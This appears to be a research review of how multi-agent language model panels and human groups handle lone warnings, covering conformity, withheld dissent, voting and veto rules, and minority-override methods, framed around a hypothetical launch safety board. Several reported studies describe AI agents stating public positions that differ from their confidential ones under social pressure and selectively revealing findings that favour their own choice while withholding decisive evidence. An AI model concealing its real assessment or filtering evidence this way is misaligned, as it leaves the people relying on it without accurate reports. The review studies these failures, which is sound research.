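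These figures probably overstate how often agents ignored a correct dissenter. When two agents in a team of three agree on a wrong answer, the third may give the same answer or a different wrong one, in which case there was no correct dissenter to ignore.

Debate still helped a great deal overall. The share of puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17% before debate to 69% after it for four-character puzzles, and from 3% to 36% for eight-character puzzles. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare but had the strongest positive association with final accuracy. Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments. Agents that followed the highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time.

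Good arguments did not always persuade teammates, however. On the eight-character puzzles, when the strong model GPT-5-mini gave highly rated arguments, its teammates ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues think weaker agents could not tell how good the arguments were. The two models had different teammates, which may explain some of the gap. A specialist on a human board could also struggle to persuade the others if none of them can follow the evidence.

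### Persuasion and conformity

An agent that switches to another agent's answer may have been convinced by the argument or may have followed the majority, or it might have changed its mind even without seeing the other answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five agents that all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents first answered multiple-choice exam questions alone. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering with no new information, seeing the others' answers, and seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

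Agents changed 37% of their answers when they simply reconsidered them, so in an experiment without this check, many changes would have been wrongly attributed to the group. Even when an agent kept its answer after reconsidering, it switched to another agent's answer 29% of the time after seeing only the answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

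In another 487 cases, an agent switched only after seeing the reasoning. These switches were no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new mistakes. Hao and colleagues also compared agents with similar numbers of peers on their side. When at least one peer was right, wrong agents adopted a right answer about 33% of the time after seeing the answers alone, while right agents adopted a wrong one about 24% of the time. Adding the reasoning raised these figures to 40% and 32%. The agents were somewhat more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, but the reasoning made them more likely to accept both and didn't widen the gap.

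The number of correct peers had a much larger effect. Hao and colleagues constructed cases that varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peers were right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The first correct peer raised accuracy by only 8.4 percentage points, compared with 47.2 for the second.

Following the majority can be reasonable when answering an exam question, because every agent has seen the question and each answer is some evidence about it, but it is a poor way to judge the bolt test, which only the inspector has seen. In these experiments, no agent had a fact that the others lacked, so the results show how models treat a lone answer and only suggest how they would treat a lone warning.

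Hao and colleagues tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive by having one peer present the same wrong answer in four ways. They used 500 cases built from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of being easily misled, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary debate.

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
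| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o gave extra weight to text that merely looked like reasoning, whereas the same text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more sceptical. Reasoning about the particular question misled all three models most easily. The longer messages may have had some effect just because they were longer. If specific reasons also strengthen a correct warning, an agent should describe the failed test and explain how it affects the parachute, not only object to the launch. But a confident agent with a wrong explanation would have the same advantage.

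Status can also matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites other experiments from the same year in which an agent reasoned correctly, but capable peers or users it took for experts overrode its reasoning.

Telling agents to resist their peers does not easily solve the problem. Hao and colleagues told agents to judge independently in the fifth of cases where they seemed most likely to follow the others. This reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction could not help agents tell a good reason to switch from a bad one.

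### What success with all the facts leaves unexplained

Those who think disclosure is the main problem can reply that models usually decide correctly when they have all the facts. Li and colleagues' forced-disclosure test, in which accuracy rose above 90%, strongly supports this reply. It also counts against the form of the discounting view in which facts get too little weight because nobody else can confirm them. Each decisive fact appeared on only one agent's list, so no other agent could confirm it, but the models still used it. Lack of confirmation may therefore be less of a problem for language models than for people.

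The reply does not cover facts that agents learn after forming a preference, because the agents in that test had all the lists from the first round. If researchers had tested the students in the professorship experiment only with full information, they would also have concluded that the students could weigh the evidence properly.

The reply also holds only if the task is fairly easy once all the facts are available, as most HiddenBench tasks are designed to be. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, every agent had all the information from the start, yet teams began with complete solutions to only 17% of even the smallest puzzles, and agents in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong.

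On a safety board, someone has usually formed an opinion before all the facts arrive. When the bolt fails on Tuesday, the other three members may have already spent months preparing for Friday's launch, which puts them in much the same position as the students who had already named a favourite.

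## The view that members hold warnings back

On this view, groups lose many warnings because members choose to hold them back. The inspector may remember the bolt test and understand what it means for Friday, but decide not to mention it, perhaps because the flight director has promised the customer a date or because the last engineer who delayed a launch regretted it. A member can also withhold a warning by voting to launch while privately thinking it unsafe.

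How to get a member to share a warning depends on why they held it back. If an inspector hasn't got round to mentioning the bolt, a direct question will probably bring it out, but an inspector who fears the consequences can evade the question by replying that most of the tests went well. Li and colleagues' forced-disclosure test cannot distinguish these cases, because it brings out both concealed and neglected facts.

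### Reasons to keep a fact back

In 2004, Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero pointed out that research on hidden profiles had assumed that group members cooperate, according to *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009). People in real groups also want to look competent, take credit or gain status, and controlling access to a valuable fact can bring status. They may therefore choose to share some facts and withhold others.

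Toma and Butera tested this with a puzzle about a road accident. Groups of three students had to work out which of four suspects was guilty. Each student's sheet listed the same 19 facts, mostly background, plus three clues that the other two students didn't have. Together, the nine clues cleared three suspects and pointed to the fourth, but each sheet on its own suggested a different innocent person. The students kept their sheets during the discussion and knew which clues only they had, so forgetting could explain little of any failure to mention them.

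Half the groups were told to find the best answer together. In the other half, each student was told to outdo the others by being the first to offer the best answer, and the discussion stopped when one of them handed in a name. There was no prize for a correct answer. The first experiment had 30 groups and the second had 28.

| | Cooperating, first experiment | Competing, first experiment | Cooperating, second experiment | Competing, second experiment |
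|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member chose correctly | 93% | 33% | 85% | 22% |
| Groups in which at least one member did | 93% | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Unshared clues as a share of all facts mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Statements ruling out a suspect, per group | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Competing groups mentioned fewer unshared clues but not reliably fewer shared facts, so they were not just talking less. Their discussions were shorter, averaging 131 seconds in the first experiment compared with 216 for cooperating groups, which may be why some clues went unmentioned. Toma and Butera reply that someone in the cooperating groups had also proposed the final answer after about 131 seconds. In the second experiment, students who competed reported more mistrust of each other, and this statistically accounted for the drop in unshared clues.

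Withheld clues may not have been the main reason competing groups failed. When Toma and Butera analysed sharing clues and ruling out suspects together, only ruling out suspects reliably predicted correct decisions. That would favour the view that groups hear warnings but don't use them. However, sharing a clue and using it are hard to separate, because a student who says "It can't be Mrs Y, because the guilty person is a man" does both at once. Each experiment also had only about 30 groups, which is too few to separate their effects well statistically.

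The cooperating groups solved a hidden profile about as often as groups with full information usually solve a problem, and they mentioned a larger share of their unshared clues than of their shared facts. Members seem quite good at bringing up a fact when they know that only they have it and they have no reason to withhold it.

### Fear of speaking up

Someone who wants the group to succeed may still stay silent out of fear. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks. Members of such a team are confident that the others will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Edmondson distinguished this from cohesiveness, because a close-knit group can suppress disagreement.

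Lean Blog (2020), introducing an interview with Edmondson, describes how even capable people hesitate to challenge a senior colleague. They may worry that a question will make them look uninformed or that reporting an error will damage their reputation. The inspector could have both worries, because the test rig may turn out to be faulty and the inspector may have approved that batch of bolts.

Edmondson found that psychologically safe teams performed better, apparently because they did more to learn from their work, such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. This is indirect evidence about warnings because it concerns overall team performance rather than how many warnings members held back. People may also feel safer in a team that is already doing well. Toma and Butera cite more specific evidence from Larson and colleagues, who found that high-status members mentioned more unshared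 information than low-status members. Fear among low-status members would produce that difference, but so would a chair who gives senior people more time to talk.

### A threshold for silence

A member who hides a disagreement gives the others less reason to reconsider, and may come to accept the answer they stated publicly. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how these effects combine in groups of language models. Each agent has a private answer and a public answer, each either right or wrong. In every round, the agent sees some of the others' public answers. If most match its private answer, it states that answer. If most differ, it goes along with the majority with probability c, the withholding rate, and otherwise states its own answer.

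An agent that goes along with the majority also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so the more disagreement it sees.

Suppose one agent is right in a large group where nearly everyone is wrong. In one example, Mansuri and colleagues set *a* to 0.5 and assume that an agent facing unanimous disagreement always reconsiders, and that reconsidering leads to the right answer 80% of the time.

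If the agent with the right answer speaks up, it faces unanimous disagreement, reconsiders, and has a 20% chance of giving up the right answer. But its statement can also make others reconsider. If three agents each see it alongside two wrong answers, each has a one-in-three chance of reconsidering and then an 80% chance of being right. On average, the group gains 3 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.8 correct members from these three and loses 0.2 from the speaker, so the net correction rate, γ, is 0.6. In general, γ = ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is the chance of reconsidering when everyone disagrees and r is the chance that reconsidering leads to the right answer.

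If the agent goes along with the majority instead, nobody else has a reason to change, and the agent itself loses the right answer with probability a. Averaging over speaking and staying silent, each correct agent becomes

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

correct agents. The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires (1 − c)γ to be greater than ca. Rearranging gives the critical withholding rate:

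c* = γ/(γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27, so the correct minority grows. If they withhold 70% of the time, it is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, and the minority dies out. Agents in the model respond to the previous round's statements, which slows both the growth and the decline, giving long-run factors of about 1.18 and 0.87. The threshold stays the same.

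The formula implies that silence does the most harm when people come to believe what they said in public. If a falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.86, because members who kept quiet in one round still have the right answer in the next and may state it. Above the threshold, a group can still reach the right answer if enough members start with it.

These are averages for large groups with many rounds. A board of four that meets once before a launch has little time for a minority to grow. Even at a withholding rate of 30%, well below the threshold, its inspector stays silent in about three of every ten reviews.

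### Testing the threshold on language models

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel chose between two candidates by counting positive findings. The shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had three private findings, two of them for the stronger candidate, so in total they had four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. In some panels, up to three agents had enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate on their own.

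The agents first answered independently and then had three rounds of discussion. In each round, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private finding. The researchers also asked the agent for its own answer in a separate prompt and promised that nobody on the panel would see the reply.

Some panels were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some were told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it in public would have negative consequences, and some were told neither. Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction and most under the agreement instruction. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion helped less as a group's withholding rate rose relative to its own threshold. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required facts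 from several documents.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld less than the other models. However, they privately adopted the majority's answer so often that their thresholds were very low, and their withholding stayed above those thresholds under all three instructions. The researchers then turned reasoning off in five models and as low as possible in a sixth. Discussion helped more in all six, although withholding did not change consistently. With less reasoning, agents were more likely to correct a wrong answer and, in most cases, less likely to adopt the majority's.

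The reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that supported the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker OpenAI model from 2024, was more likely to reveal the decisive evidence. Its teams used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion. The limit of one finding per round does not explain the omissions, because an agent with three private findings had enough rounds to reveal all of them.

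An agent that prefers the weaker candidate may share information selectively to support its answer, much as Stasser and Titus expected people to do, rather than to conceal anything. An inspector who had decided that the bolt failure was a fluke might leave it out for the same reason, not out of fear.

Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding itself reduces the benefit of discussion by controlling what agents published in four of the models. When they replaced each public answer with the majority's answer, the benefit nearly disappeared. When they published each agent's private answer instead, the benefit rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal.

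That result makes it hard to blame concealment for the newer models' failures. The withholding rate counts every case where an agent privately disagreed with the majority and then stated the majority's answer, even if its private answer changed in the same round. Arguments or new evidence may have persuaded such an agent. In these cases, the reasoning models' private answers had usually changed to the majority's too. By this measure, an inspector who described the failed test, heard a convincing explanation for it and voted to launch would count as withholding dissent.

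The threshold is also of little use for judging the effect of a decisive fact, because the model tracks only whether answers are right. An agent that says "no" has the same influence in the model as one that describes the failed bolt. In the experiments, groups that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, and they did so when agents shared private findings. The assumption that agents reconsider more when they see more disagreement also held in only a minority of settings.

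How much agents withheld depended on the kind of fact they had. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option, giving its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld more in the hiring task, where one finding changes the count by only one. The bolt test is more like the HiddenBench facts, so its holder probably has a better chance than the hiring results suggest.

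### What agents say off the record

The hiring panels had little at stake socially unless an instruction specified otherwise. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, gave agents reasons to stay silent like those a junior employee might have. Two agents using the same model discussed whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. On each of five turns, an agent gave a confidential answer and then a public one that its partner could read. In some discussions, the background gave one agent a reason not to disagree, such as owing its partner a favour or soon needing the partner's support, but the prompt never included an instruction to agree.

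The agent's confidential and public positions differed on 39.9% of turns with this pressure and 2.8% without it. When the added background supported the agent's own position, they differed on only 0.5% of turns, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Under pressure, the two positions differed on more than 90% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% to 67% for GPT-5.4, and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one promotion case, an agent said confidentially that it had supported the committee partly out of regard for its sponsor, but that the evidence "remains insufficient".

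The experiment shows that pressure from a single partner, without a majority, can be enough to make an agent's public position differ from its confidential one. It cannot show that the confidential position was better, because the decisions had no right answer.

In a larger group, each silent objector can also make the others feel more alone. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members privately reject something but go along with it because each thinks the rest accept it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) set up discussions among 20 agents, 16 of which had instructions that gave them private objections to a policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these objectors did not oppose the policy in public. Their instructions also told them to fit in and described apparent support for the policy, but 52% to 92% still conformed when YS removed both prompts.

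A lone dissenter rarely changed this. YS inserted a message that expressed serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's discussions, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. Saying that several others privately shared the concerns worked better for some models. For Llama 3.3, it raised the share of discussions with such a rise from 9% to 47%, but for Kimi-K2.7 the share stayed at zero.

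The set-up partly explains the size of these effects. The instructions labelled each objection "your private belief", which could lead a model to keep it private. The dissenter also gave no specific reason for its concerns. An inspector who told the board only of "serious concerns" might do just as badly, but an inspector can also show the board the test report.

### Misjudging what the others think

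Agents may also change their answers without being given a reason to please the group. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) used 480 invented cases from fields such as banking, hiring and workplace safety. Four agents first decided alone whether to proceed, block the case or defer it for review. They then read comments, supposedly from the other agents, that hinted at a particular wrong choice without stating a vote.

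In one case, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous wallets. The right answer is to defer, but the comments lean towards approval. One points out that the client has supplied all the required documents, and another that unusual transactions are normal in its line of business.

All nine models did worse after reading the comments, by between 12.7 and 47.8 percentage points. The researchers then showed each agent the decisions the others had made alone, and most models recovered. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for six of the nine models.

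| Model | Deciding alone | After the comments | After seeing the others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

In 47.3% of cases with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents were right alone, but at most one was right after the comments. Neutral comments about weighing the facts carefully did much less harm to most models, so the harm came more from the hints than from the presence of other speakers.

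It is less clear that the agents were withholding anything. Sheshanarayana and colleagues did not ask them for a second private decision after the comments, so an agent that switched may have changed its mind. The comments contained arguments as well as social hints, and an agent could have found the point about the client's documents convincing regardless of the group's opinion.

The agents also misjudged each other's views. Gemini-3.5-Flash, for example, was wrong 77% of the time about what most of the others had privately decided. But it had to guess from comments alone, which the researchers had prepared to be misleading, so even a correct reading of them would often lead to the wrong guess.

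The recovery also has a simple explanation, which Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge. Agents deciding alone were right about three-quarters of the time, so seeing three such decisions gives an agent good evidence about the answer, whatever it believed about its colleagues. The method could therefore do less for a hidden profile, where most of the private verdicts are wrong. The inspector's lone vote would help only if it led someone to ask for the reason behind it.

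### Whether a private answer is a belief

A model's confidential answer may not be what it really thinks. The model produces both its public and its confidential answers by responding to a prompt, and a promise of secrecy may lead it to write what a person in that role would confide. Ghaffarizadeh et al. and Mansuri et al. both decline to call these answers beliefs.

Agents sometimes change their answers because the answers are unstable, as Hao and colleagues found when they had agents reconsider them. Mansuri and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes changed their private answers when nobody had disagreed and there was no new evidence. Instability cannot explain most of the 39.9% that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues measured, because the same comparison without social pressure gave 2.8%.

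How researchers ask for the private answer also affects the results. Mansuri and colleagues used a separate prompt because a model that has just given a public answer tends to keep its private one consistent with it. When they asked for both answers in one reply, the estimated internalisation rate changed, though the withholding rate changed less. In YS's experiment, the instructions supplied the objections, so an agent that repeated them in private showed only that it could follow those instructions.

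A confidential answer could still be useful if it contained information that the public answer lacked. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose groups gained more from discussion when the researchers published its private answers. *Phantom Consensus* provides weaker evidence. Its agents' private decisions were more accurate, but the agents made them before seeing any misleading comments, so privacy may not explain the difference.

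In a stronger test, researchers would tell one agent about the failed bolt test, set a penalty for objecting, and ask for its confidential verdict. They would then put the same agent in sole charge of the launch, with no penalty for stopping it. If the agent's confidential verdicts matched its actions under every wording of the question, we could reasonably call those verdicts beliefs, at least in the sense that they guide action.

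For a safety panel, it is more useful to know whether a member would reveal the failed test itself when asked in confidence. Mansuri and colleagues could not learn this from their private question, because it asked only which candidate the agent preferred.

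## The view that reviewers should judge separately and have their votes counted

If groups lose warnings by repeating shared facts, discounting new ones and going along with the majority, perhaps they should talk less. On this view, each reviewer should study the case alone and record a verdict, and a fixed rule should combine the verdicts. Reviewers can't defer to a senior colleague whose opinion they haven't heard. The US Food and Drug Administration has its advisers vote simultaneously for a similar reason, although they discuss the case first.

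### The argument for counting votes

The mathematical case goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has the same chance p of choosing the right one. If p is above 0.5, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. At p = 0.6, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, in a group of 25 about 85%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

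Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the chance for N voters is at least

1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

The formula squares the distance between p and a half, so halving that distance means the group needs four times as many voters for the same guarantee. A similar result holds for questions with more than two answers. Voters then only have to be more likely to pick the right answer than any other single answer, even if most of them miss it.

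By the same reasoning, adding members makes a majority less accurate when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. At p = 0.4, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. In the version of the 1985 student election that favoured candidate B, most members already preferred B before the discussion. Polling more people who had read the same kind of material would have made B's victory more certain.

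Condorcet's argument also requires voters to err independently. Language models learn from similar text and so tend to share mistakes, as *Minority Sentinel* points out. Misleading messages that every reviewer reads before voting would also violate that assumption.

### Votes with and without a debate

Choi and colleagues tested whether debate makes a vote more accurate. Five copies of a small language model answered questions on seven subjects, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The researchers counted the first answers as votes, let the copies read each other's responses and revise over several rounds, then counted again. The table shows average accuracy, using the debate format that did best for each model after two rounds.

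| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.5% |

For Qwen, debate's shortfall came entirely from two kinds of mathematics. On arithmetic, voting scored 99% without debate and 76% after two rounds of it. On the other five subjects, two-round debate was slightly ahead, averaging 70.3% to 69.1%. For Llama, voting without debate stayed about 1.5 points ahead on those five subjects. The evidence that debate does harm is therefore weaker than the averages suggest, but debate added little in any subject.

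Some earlier reports of large gains from debate may reflect how researchers extracted answers from the agents' responses. With the extraction program from an earlier debate experiment, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to mark their final answers clearly, voting won by 94% to 89%.

They explain the results with a model of debate in which each agent has some points for each answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of its points. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answer correctly. When three do, each agent then has six points to four, which is still 60%. If four answer correctly, everyone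 rises to 70%, and if only one does, everyone falls to 40%. Over many debates the gains and losses cancel out.

Choi and colleagues prove that when all the agents are identical and see all of each other's answers, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. Talking therefore does not raise an agent's expected accuracy, and the benefit comes from counting several answers instead of one.

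In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed fairly level from the first round of debate to the fifth on most subjects, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. Its accuracy on arithmetic was only 54% in the first round, compared with 81% for agents answering alone. The debating Qwen agents seem to have been talked out of correct answers, which the model does not predict.

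More importantly, the model does not represent facts that only one agent knows. Each answer adds one point regardless of the reasons given, so the inspector's report of a failed bolt test would count the same as a "no" without any reasons. The agents in the experiments had also all read the same question. On HiddenBench, where each agent has a fact the others lack, a vote before the discussion would almost always have failed, so even a poor discussion was better than none.

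Choi and colleagues also showed that debate can beat voting when agents keep a right answer once they have given it. After five rounds under this rule, the group's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting alone. A real panel could not use the rule, because the researchers needed the answer key to know which answers to keep. But the result shows that discussion helps when agents are more easily moved towards the truth than away from it, and a test report that anyone can check might have that effect. Two more practical variants favoured the previous round's majority answer. They improved on ordinary debate but on average did not beat a simple vote, and they would make things harder for a lone dissenter.

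### Exchanging estimates anonymously

A group can also exchange judgments without holding a discussion. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The summary may include reasons as well as numbers.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested a version that used only numbers. They recruited 2,941 clinicians for 84 online trials covering seven invented patients. Each clinician estimated a risk, such as the chance of a serious heart problem within six weeks, and recommended a treatment, three times in all, with two minutes for each attempt. In 56 trials, the researchers linked each clinician to four anonymous others, whose average risk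 estimate the clinician saw before the second and third attempts. In the other 28, the clinicians reconsidered alone.

Accuracy, on a scale where 100% is a perfect estimate, rose from 76.3% to 81.3% in the linked groups and from 76.8% to 79.3% among those working alone. The share recommending the right treatment rose by 7.3 points in the linked groups and 4.3 points among those working alone, although nobody had seen anyone else's recommendation. The clinicians who started in the bottom quarter for accuracy gained most, improving from 46% to 63% when linked and from 47% to 56% alone, while the top quarter fell by about three points in both conditions.

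Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to clinicians with poor estimates revising them more than those with good ones, which gave the good estimates more influence on the group. An inspector with a test report also has reason to hold firm. But these clinicians had all read the same case, so they could share only their judgments of it.

Such an exchange might work slowly when only one member has a warning. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a parachute failure at 29% and stays there, while the other three board members start at 1%. Each of the three sees an average of about 10% from the rest of the board. If they move halfway towards the average they see, they reach about 6% after one exchange and 10% after two. They have noticed that somebody is worried, but they are still far below 29%, and they don't know that a bolt failed.

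### A lone warning under different decision rules

How well separate votes protect a warning depends on how many votes it takes to stop a proposal. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each has a 0.6 chance of flagging a dangerous proposal and a 0.1 chance of flagging a harmless one.

Under majority rule, at least three must flag a hazard. The chance of three, four or five flags is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

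so the panel misses 32% of hazards. The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. If any member can veto the proposal, the panel misses a hazard only when all five do, which happens 0.4⁵ = 1% of the time. But it approves a harmless proposal only when nobody objects, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Now suppose that only one reviewer has the evidence. That reviewer still flags the hazard with a chance of 0.6, but the other four see an ordinary proposal and flag it with a chance of 0.1. If the informed reviewer flags it, a majority needs at least two more flags from the other four, which has a chance of

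1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052

If the informed reviewer misses the hazard, at least three of the other four must flag it, which has a probability of 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.004. Under majority rule, the panel therefore catches the hazard 0.6 × 0.052 + 0.4 × 0.004 = 3% of the time. If any reviewer can veto, the panel misses the hazard only when the informed reviewer misses it and the other four all approve, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9⁴ = 0.26. The panel then catches it 74% of the time.

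| Flags needed to stop a proposal | Stops a hazard all five could see | Stops a hazard only one could see | Stops a harmless proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 99% | 74% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 23% | 8% |
| Three (majority) | 68% | 3% | 0.9% |

Requiring two flags removes most of the protection for a lone warning, though it seems a sensible compromise when every reviewer has the evidence. Even the 74% is partly luck, because the informed reviewer accounts for only 60 points. The other 14 come from cases where that reviewer missed the hazard and someone else objected for no good reason.

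Whether the veto is worth its false alarms depends on how common hazards are and how bad each mistake is. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is dangerous and only one reviewer can see why. In a thousand proposals, a veto would catch about seven more hazards than majority rule but block about 397 more harmless proposals. It would be worthwhile if missing a hazard were more than about 56 times as bad as blocking a harmless proposal. A board might accept that trade-off for a crewed flight but not for a software update it could easily reverse.

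The board can also reduce the veto's false alarms by discouraging careless objections. If reviewers flagged only 2% of the proposals that looked ordinary to them, the false-alarm rate would fall from 41% to 10%, and the veto would still stop 63% of the hazards known to one reviewer. Asking for evidence with each veto might achieve this, as long as it did not also deter the inspector from objecting.

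A veto does not help when the clues are scattered, like those about the sealant. Each member of such a panel would flag the capsule at the ordinary rate of 0.1, so the panel would stop it just as often as it stops a harmless one.

### Vetoes among model judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested minority vetoes by having 14 language models judge comments that other models had written to help students correct 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts had checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that was not there.

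The 14 judges were too lenient. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

Among 1,000 comments with the same share of invalid ones, 75 would be invalid. The majority vote would catch about 14 of them and the four-judge veto about 23. But the veto would also reject about 42 valid comments, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if a person then checks each rejected comment.

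All 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid comments, so letting any one judge reject a comment would have caught at most 74% of the invalid ones. The judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid comments, so the same rule might have rejected up to 42% of those. These figures happen to be very close to the ones for a lone warning in the worked example, but here every judge had the same evidence, and the failures came from leniency and poor judgment.

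Jain and colleagues needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold. They chose it because it gave the most accurate estimates of how often each model wrote valid comments, which is a different aim from catching dangerous items. A safety panel would have to set its own threshold, and it may have few past failures to base it on.

Their results also show a practical advantage of counting objections instead of approvals. The judges failed to give a usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because they had not copied the comment correctly. A rule that required a set number of approvals treated these missing verdicts as rejections. The veto rule ignored them, and its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers repaired the data.

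### Choosing when to overrule the majority

A panel could avoid some of the veto's false alarms by overruling the majority only when the minority seems likely to be right. In *Minority Sentinel*, three models from different companies answered 1,754 test questions and debated each for two rounds. They finished split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them, about one in four. Always siding with the lone model would have corrected 175 answers but replaced 511 correct answers with wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 19 points.

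The researchers instead trained a small statistical program on the debate records. It used 22 features, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it added new arguments and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. The program overruled the majority 48 times, 39 times correctly and nine times wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it made 70 corrections and 94 new mistakes.

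The program did best where the agents could check each other's work. On school mathematics, it rescued 11 of the 16 correct minorities and made no mistakes. On common-sense questions, it rescued 3 of 54 and wrongly overruled the majority twice. A failed bolt test is more like the mathematics, because somebody can look up the batch number. The gain of 1.71 points may be a little too high, since the researchers chose the program's cut-off for each subject using the same predictions they scored it on.

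The program also left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. It was cautious because the scoring penalized a wrong reversal as much as a missed one. By the same figures, always siding with the lone agent would be worthwhile if missing a correct minority were more than about three times as bad as following a wrong one. We can't apply that ratio to a launch board, because a lone quiz answer is not a safety warning, but it shows how much the right policy depends on how bad each kind of error is.

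Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, go further and compare the agents' reasons. Their system, AgentAuditor, divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that agree into a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch, another model reads the steps before it and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported side. The researchers trained this model on examples in which the more popular side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

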